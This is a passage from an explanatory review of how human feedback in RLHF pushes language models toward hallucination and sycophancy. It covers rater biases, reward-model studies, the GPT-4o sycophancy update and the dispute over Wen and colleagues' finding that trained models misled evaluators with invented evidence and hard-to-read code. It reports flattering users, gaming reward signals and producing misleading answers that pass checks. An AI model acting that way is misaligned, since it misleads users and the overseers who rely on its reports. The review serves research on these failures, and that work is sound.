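Overjustification, by contrast, could occur when a model knows a simple fact but its rater distrusts short answers. The model adds a dozen genuine references and several long quotations. The rater stops underestimating the answer, but a reader now has to search a page of text for the fact.

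Making the rater more suspicious would not solve the problem in this example. If she believed that fewer than two-thirds of references were real, invented ones would stop earning a reward, but so would real ones. Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training to account for what the rater could not see, assuming that the developer knew her beliefs exactly. In small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard training had failed. In the remaining case, the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The same difficulty arises if real and invented references look alike on the page, because the rater's votes reflect only her average opinion of the two, and someone has to open the source to tell them apart.

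The theorem assumes unlimited feedback from a consistent rater and does not give the size of either effect. In practice, a rater who checks a few references at random may help a lot, because the developer then gets some feedback that depends on whether a source exists.

### Do raters and reward models punish uncertainty?

The calculation at the start assigned abstentions a 50% approval rate. If raters dislike uncertainty, the true rate is lower and guessing has an even greater advantage. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets used for RLHF and found that raters were biased against uncertain language. It argues that the problem will remain under any training method that uses these judgements, because the bias is in the judgements themselves.

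Reward models show a similar preference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same answer with either a high or a low confidence score attached. All the reward models tested tended to favour the high-confidence version, some more than others. The study also found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence across five sets of questions.

Newer work still finds this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the right answer was the one expressing uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A preference for directness is much harder to defend for wrong answers, where a hedge at least warns the reader, than for right answers, which hedging makes less useful.

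The same study includes a correction that reduced the bias in every model tested. The corrected models favoured uncertain answers more strongly on questions where they were less certain, as a developer would want. But the correction also raised their preference for uncertain answers in general, so a developer would need to check that the resulting model does not hedge everything.

Hedging differs from abstaining, and a rater who dislikes "I think it may be 1974" might still respect "I don't know". These studies therefore support a low value of $a$ only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues reprint a GPT-4 result that also gives indirect support. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less closely afterwards. The result doesn't show how much of this change came from raters.

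However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The approval formula helps reconcile these findings with the earlier evidence. Many raters can recognise a popular myth or look it up quickly, so the detection rate is high and training discourages the model from repeating it. A made-up court case or a false claim about an obscure side effect is much harder to catch.

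### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that measures guessing separately from lack of knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer scores close to 100%, and one that always abstains in those cases scores 0%.

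When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%. Artificial Analysis (2025) described this as less than a third of the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which puts both above 84%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But easy questions contribute few wrong answers, and the fall among Google's models from over 84% to 11% or less is too large for the change of questions to explain.

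Not every leading model has changed in this way. The benchmark also reports a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones equally. If this score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the published figures imply roughly the following results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
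| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it didn't get a question right, it apparently gave a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time rather than declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions and made far fewer mistakes. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors should be penalized. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

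A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In September 2026, before the questions changed, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and gets its low rate by abstaining on almost all the other questions.

These results show that developers can now build capable models that abstain when they lack an answer. But all the benchmark's questions have known answers, so mistakes are easy to catch, and a developer can train a model to abstain by penalising them. The benchmark cannot show whether the model would also abstain on a question about a patient's unusual combination of drugs, where the rater may miss an error.

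### Causes that do not involve raters

Models would hallucinate to some extent even if nobody rated them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to cover questions and abstentions.

Birthdays are the standard example. A model that has learned only to predict text will usually complete "She was born on" with a date, because the text it learned from does. If it has never seen this person's birthday, no pattern lets it work out the date, so it will almost always be wrong. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such gaps are. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one that has not appeared at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only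 once in the training text, the model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The formal result holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified setting where each fact is random and unrelated to the others:

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. With $s$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a model that matches the text closely has an error rate of at least 18%.

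A finished product can avoid hallucination despite the bound. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and the bound allows this because the model's $\delta$ is large. Training after the text-prediction stage can make a model abstain more often. Rare facts therefore help explain why $p$ is low on some questions, while $d$ and $a$ influence whether the model learns to abstain on those questions.

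Other errors come from how a model processes text. Language models read text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Models also copy mistakes from their training text, and can learn false claims this way even if no rater approves them.

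Invented references are harder to explain by rarity, because a published article usually appears in many places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That could explain why a model gets a title wrong, but not why it keeps offering references after training that should have discouraged it. It may do so because raters do not open the links. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on votes from raters who must open every source and another on votes from raters who may judge by appearance, and check the references each copy gives before and after training.

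## Why agreement with the user earns approval

A false answer has an extra advantage when it agrees with the reader, because she already believes it. A patient who is sure that Paxlovid is fine with her verapamil might have to choose between an answer that confirms this and one that warns her about the ritonavir in Paxlovid. She will prefer the warning only if it changes her mind. A paid rater who has never heard of ritonavir might choose the confirmation because people are often right about their own circumstances, which makes agreement with the user a reasonable sign of a correct answer. Either of them may also find agreement more pleasant to read than a correction.

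### Agreement in preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to label which answer in each pair was more truthful, polite, concise and so on, and which agreed more with the user. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a worker would choose an answer, with the other features equal.

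Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise evenly matched, raters would prefer the one that agreed with the user at most about 56% of the time.

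However, the label for agreement covered the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so it counted both giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who wants one and supporting a user's conspiracy theory. Part of the effect therefore comes from ordinary helpfulness.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

The same researchers ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. A user states each misconception, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks for a comment. One answer agrees at length. The other either gives a bare correction ("I don't think that's right") or explains the mistake in a paragraph.

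The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This is probably partly because the agreeing answer was a paragraph and the correction was a sentence. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but in the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

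Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between the answer that agreed with the user and the correction with an explanation. The researchers told them not to look anything up, so that they would resemble non-expert judges. The workers also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them had written the user's message, so they had less reason than a real user to want it confirmed.

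The false arguments were unusually strong. The researchers had instructed a model to "deceive and fool humans" with subtle falsehoods, generated 4,096 attempts at each answer, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They got the corrections by simply asking for a refutation of the belief. The experiment therefore shows how non-experts might fare against a capable model that had learned to win their approval, but it is a poor guide to the answers they usually see.

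The difficulty scale is also rough. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. This probability was below 1% for 76% of them, so tiny differences separate most of the groups. The researchers concede that a few of the statements may be true, and the ranking would tend to place those toward the hard end. The hardest group includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which is at least arguable, so a worker who sided with the user on it may have been right.

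Sharma and colleagues also tested whether optimising for this reward made models more sycophantic, with mixed results. One test used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Choosing from up to 32 answers this way made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed.

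The reward model apparently had some ability to recognise the truth but was not using it. When the researchers added a request for honest, accurate answers before each conversation, the same reward model picked less sycophantic answers.

### From reward to behaviour

Mixed results like these are easier to understand with the theory that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, developed. They consider an idealised form of RLHF that finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base policy. The trained model then gives answer $y$ with probability

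$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base policy, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r(y)}$, which is larger for answers with more reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

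Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when agreement and high weight go together among the answers that it already gives.

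A second version of the formula separates the two groups of answers. Let $q$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers. The change is then

$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$$

Under light pressure, $m_1 - m_0$ has the same sign as the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive tilt therefore makes the model agree more.

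Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, the effect depends on the model's knowledge. The factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time. It is zero for a model that always corrects the user, because training then has no agreeing answers to promote. The largest changes come on prompts where the model is uncertain. These probably overlap with the prompts that raters are unsure about, since an obscure drug interaction, for example, is hard for both.

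### From raters' choices to reward

The tilt comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. A choice between two agreeing answers cannot show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If raters pick the agreeing answer in a mixed pair with probability $P$, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a reward difference of

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

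If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, the reward difference is about +0.41. If they pick it 40% of the time, the difference is about −0.41. The average difference over all mixed pairs equals the reward tilt if the formula fits raters' choices exactly and the developer has unlimited data.

Suppose raters who know the truth still prefer the agreeing answer 10% of the time, perhaps through carelessness, while the others prefer it 60% of the time. If a share $k$ of raters know the truth, then

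$$P = 0.1k + 0.6(1-k) = 0.6 - 0.5k$$

This is above one half, and the tilt is positive, when fewer than 20% of raters know. If all agreeing answers to the prompt share one reward and all correcting answers share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta \times \text{tilt}}$.

| Raters who know | Reward tilt | Starts at 50%, pressure 1 | Starts at 50%, pressure 5 | Starts at 2%, pressure 5 |
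|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.20 | 55% | 73% | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 30% | −0.20 | 45% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 50% | −0.62 | 35% | 4% | 0.1% |

The last three columns show how often the model agrees with the false belief after training. Raising the share of informed raters from 10% to 30% reverses the result, so a developer in this position would not need every rater to be an expert. The pressure values are illustrative, because realistic ones depend on how the developer scales the reward.

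Pressure affects a confident model less, but still makes it agree more often. For the model that started at 2%, the rate of agreement rises by only 3 percentage points at pressure 5, but this more than doubles it. At pressure 20, the model would agree 53% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the votes of more raters, which could help or hurt depending on how many raters are informed. With 10% informed, a single rater picks the agreeing answer 55% of the time and a majority of five picks it 59% of the time, nearly doubling the margin above 50%. With 30% informed, majority voting strengthens the preference for the correction by the same amount.

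The assumption of equal rewards within each group also matters. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. That one answer has such a low reward that the average tilt falls to −0.09, even though raters pick agreement in 54% of all mixed pairs. Yet at pressure 1, a model that agreed half the time would agree 57% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the absurd answer and promotes the other nine. A negative tilt is therefore fully reassuring only under very light pressure. (The opposite can happen as well, if a few corrections are so good that strong training favours them over everything else.)

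Finally, real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{tilt} \geq B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $B$ is the average of $\ln(P/(1-P))$ over mixed pairs, $\varepsilon$ is the formula's average error in predicting $P$, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Take $B = 0.20$, as with 10% informed raters, and $\delta = 0.1$. An average error of 1 percentage point still guarantees a tilt of at least 0.09, but with an error of 2 points the guarantee is gone.

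### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues used prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In each prompt, the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them. The tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rates were similar across the three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

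The reward therefore favoured correcting the user on most prompts. The 30 to 40% figure also doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured agreement or correction on each prompt, so it can't be used to determine whether sycophancy would rise or fall overall.

The researchers next used best-of-N sampling with answers from a different model. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less likely on prompts with a negative tilt. This result is unsurprising, because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the winners. Still, the test shows that the tilt carries over from answers written on instruction to answers that another model gives without such instructions. That other model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

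The researchers acknowledge that the tilt may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user probably writes more encouragingly, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception. Developers of leading products often use much larger reward models and private data, so the rates for those products could be quite different.

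### A penalty for agreement

If the problem is a reward that favours agreement, a developer could subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues propose training on

$$r(y) - \lambda A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

for prompts in which the user states a false belief. They prove that, among all the policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy, this produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. In the example with 10% informed raters, the penalty is 0.20 and exactly cancels the tilt. The model that agreed half the time before training still does so afterwards, because the penalty prevents an increase without reducing the sycophancy that was already there.

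Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score. They have not trained a model with their own penalty, so its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour is unknown.

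The penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. A doctor could label the patient's claim about verapamil, but if the raters could do so, the tilt would probably not have been positive. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Agreement is also hard to detect, because an answer can support a false belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and a model under training might learn to do this.

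### When agreement is the right answer

A study of raters' preferences faces the same problem, because a preference for agreement is only worrying if the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an AI judge that first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The judge then rates the answer on a scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

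The judge matched the majority label from three of the study's authors on 92% of 299 examples, and the labels experts agreed on for 93% of another 99. An AI judge that shares a user's misconception would label the misconception valid too and miss the sycophancy, so the method is least reliable on claims that are hard to check.

The Meta researchers applied this method to three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the dataset Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

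| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. The gaps were often largest where agreement was warranted, as the first two rows below show, but there were important exceptions.

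| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a message made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with it, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers, because that person is most likely to hold the belief it expresses. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, their annotators and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison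 cannot isolate the effect of authorship.

These findings weaken the simple account that raters generally like flattery and models learn to supply it. Whether raters reward unwarranted agreement seems to depend on the claim, the rater and the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers check their preference data by type of claim and rebalance it where raters prefer the agreeing answer too often.

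A weak average preference for agreement can still matter. The gaps look small largely because of ties in agreeableness. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the two-group formula with equal rewards, a 59% preference would move a model from 50% agreement to about 86% at pressure 5. This is not a forecast, because the 59% includes warranted agreement and the researchers did not train any models on these preferences.

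Raters could also contribute to sycophancy indirectly by rewarding warranted agreement, even if they were perfectly informed. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters who choose agreement are usually right. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may then learn that agreement is good in general.

The study did not vary raters' expertise, so it cannot show how much their ignorance contributes to their preference for agreement. In the earlier example with 10% informed raters, the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time, a gap of +10. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, whatever they knew. To tell these cases apart, a study would need to give the same pairs of answers to raters who know the subject and raters who do not.

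### Grading instructions and user profiles

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded agreement. For example, those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

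The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that emphasised each of 20 values and, in separate runs, with instructions that emphasised the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the runs that emphasised a value and 36.9% in the runs that emphasised its opposite. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, as one would expect if training were amplifying a preference in the reward.

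The 3-point increase is modest, especially since the researchers had searched for values that would favour sycophancy. A model trained with neutral instructions agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasising these values added only about 2 points. Of 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise. The effect shrank when a long conversation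 separated the profile from the message.

Raters' judgments may have helped create this tendency during the models' original training, but they cannot explain why the same model agrees more when given a profile. A developer that measures sycophancy only in conversations without personal information could therefore underestimate it. The models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The human preference data also showed a stronger preference for agreement when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

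### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users' approval directly influences a widely used model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

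Such a model is trained on several kinds of human judgement. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison quotes the company's description of an early training stage that uses "ideal responses written by humans". The April update added users' votes. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe noted that the company was using these votes as a reward for the first time and called using thumbs-up data risky.

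Users' votes differ from paid raters' labels in ways that should favour agreement. The voter usually wrote the message and may hold the belief in it, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. Users also choose when to vote, and nobody asks them to check the facts, whereas a developer can give paid raters instructions, a reference answer or questions in their own field. OpenAI defended the votes as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", as quoted in Futurism. But a patient wrongly told that her drugs are safe together has no reason to press thumbs-down unless she later falls ill.

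OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline evaluations did not catch the problem. Its testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare different users' responses to different versions of a product. Because these tests measured whether users liked the answers, they were likely to miss a fault that users liked.

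The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence against paid non-expert raters. OpenAI says the older reward had been restraining sycophancy, so some of the judgements behind it may have helped to do so.

*OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI also named its efforts to make better use of memory and fresher data as possible causes. Memory lets ChatGPT use information about a user from earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with profiles suggest that such information can increase agreement by itself, so some of the flattery may have come from stored information about users rather than from their votes.

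## Experiments on whether training makes wrong answers harder to detect

Training might make a model's false statements more convincing. This would be harder to notice than flattery, which anyone who knows the user is wrong can recognize as sycophantic. To test for it, researchers can show people a model's wrong answers from before and after training and compare how many they accept from each. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024, in what is probably still the most direct experiment on the question. The experiment is disputed because later researchers found problems in its code that change what the results mean.

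### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first was the programming task described earlier, in which the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest unit tests. In the second, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which would take a person roughly 15 minutes to read. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice.

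Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered questions about the passages, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The researchers trained Llama 2 twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments of the same kind, and the general one on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

The evaluators were reasonably well qualified. For the passages, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These were the people left after a trial round, in which the researchers dropped anyone who was careless or blindly agreed with the model. The researchers also paid more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of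 $1.50 for the passages), so the raters lacked time more than motivation.

Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
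| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that accepts the result without questioning it. After training, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers about passages, whereas random guessing would have accepted about half. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase did not come from training removing the easy mistakes.

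The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two passage experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the statistical evidence for the programming result is weak (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each passage experiment).

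As a control, the researchers trained the models again with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, and the false approval rate rose much less than before. This suggests that flaws in the original reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the earlier rise in false approvals.

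### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the original model often did it badly. Its quotations could be nonsensical or support the other answer, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. In one argument, it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be misled.

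The trained model's faulty programs usually passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's often failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job). In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The original model's program was clearly laid out, so its evaluator quickly found the mistake. The trained model's program had confusing nested loops, so its evaluator relied on tests, and the program passed them all.

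Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. More of them marked wrong answers about passages as certainly right, while the programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a program.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs without relying on people, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but the method did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets such a result only as a probe's failure to transfer from one task to another. The model may still contain a usable signal that its program is wrong.

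### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They ran the original code and got a similar pattern, with rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, so accuracy had little chance of improving.

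They traced this to two problems in the passage task. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it. The model under training was given the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not.

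They then fixed the set-up for the general reward by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix gives a rise from 36% to 70%, so the starting figure is less certain than the final one.) Reward and accuracy had increased together, the opposite of the original finding.

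This is a strong result for a small amount of work, but it covers only one of the three experiments. The researchers had a tight computing budget, as each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they did not repeat the study with people. They also changed several things at once. The prompt for their reward model describes a system that marks whether each quotation matches the passage, which would help the reward model detect invented evidence even if its reading comprehension were poor.

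To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the newer model and the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage matters a great deal. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or on how they prompted it.

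Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, since real raters face the same limits. They added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention that some passages were shortened or that others were missing.

### How much of the result survives

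The reply is convincing about the reward model but not about the model being trained. A judge who never sees the passage is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who cannot check the answer, such as a patient reading about drug interactions. Shortening the passage, however, removes information the model needs to answer. A model that has read only the first tenth of a story and must argue for an ending can do little except guess and present the guess as if it were well founded. Developers do not normally intend to train models on questions the models cannot answer, although something similar may happen by accident with obscure facts.

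People accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, and no later study has shown otherwise. But the re-examination weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, and to a similar degree.

The follow-up without the passages also fits Wen and colleagues' main claim reasonably well. They claimed that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, which does not require correctness to fall. In the follow-up, the reward rose while accuracy stayed close to chance. The model may have learned to argue more persuasively, or it may just have learned a format that the reward model scored highly. Finding out which would require showing its arguments to people.

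The control experiment is another problem for the critics if it used the same shortened passages. The model could still learn to answer more accurately when the reward was perfect, so the missing text could not then be the only reason the ordinary rewards failed to improve accuracy.

The programming result has fewer problems because running two simple tests doesn't depend on a reward model's input. But Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage dense code, which might partly explain why the trained model's programs were so hard to read.

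*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some outside support. It compared models before and after RLHF and found that more than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On its Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). But it measured how often the language occurred, so a rater might still have recognized it as misleading.

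### Training for answers that people can check

A developer could instead reward answers that make mistakes easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with an answer key.

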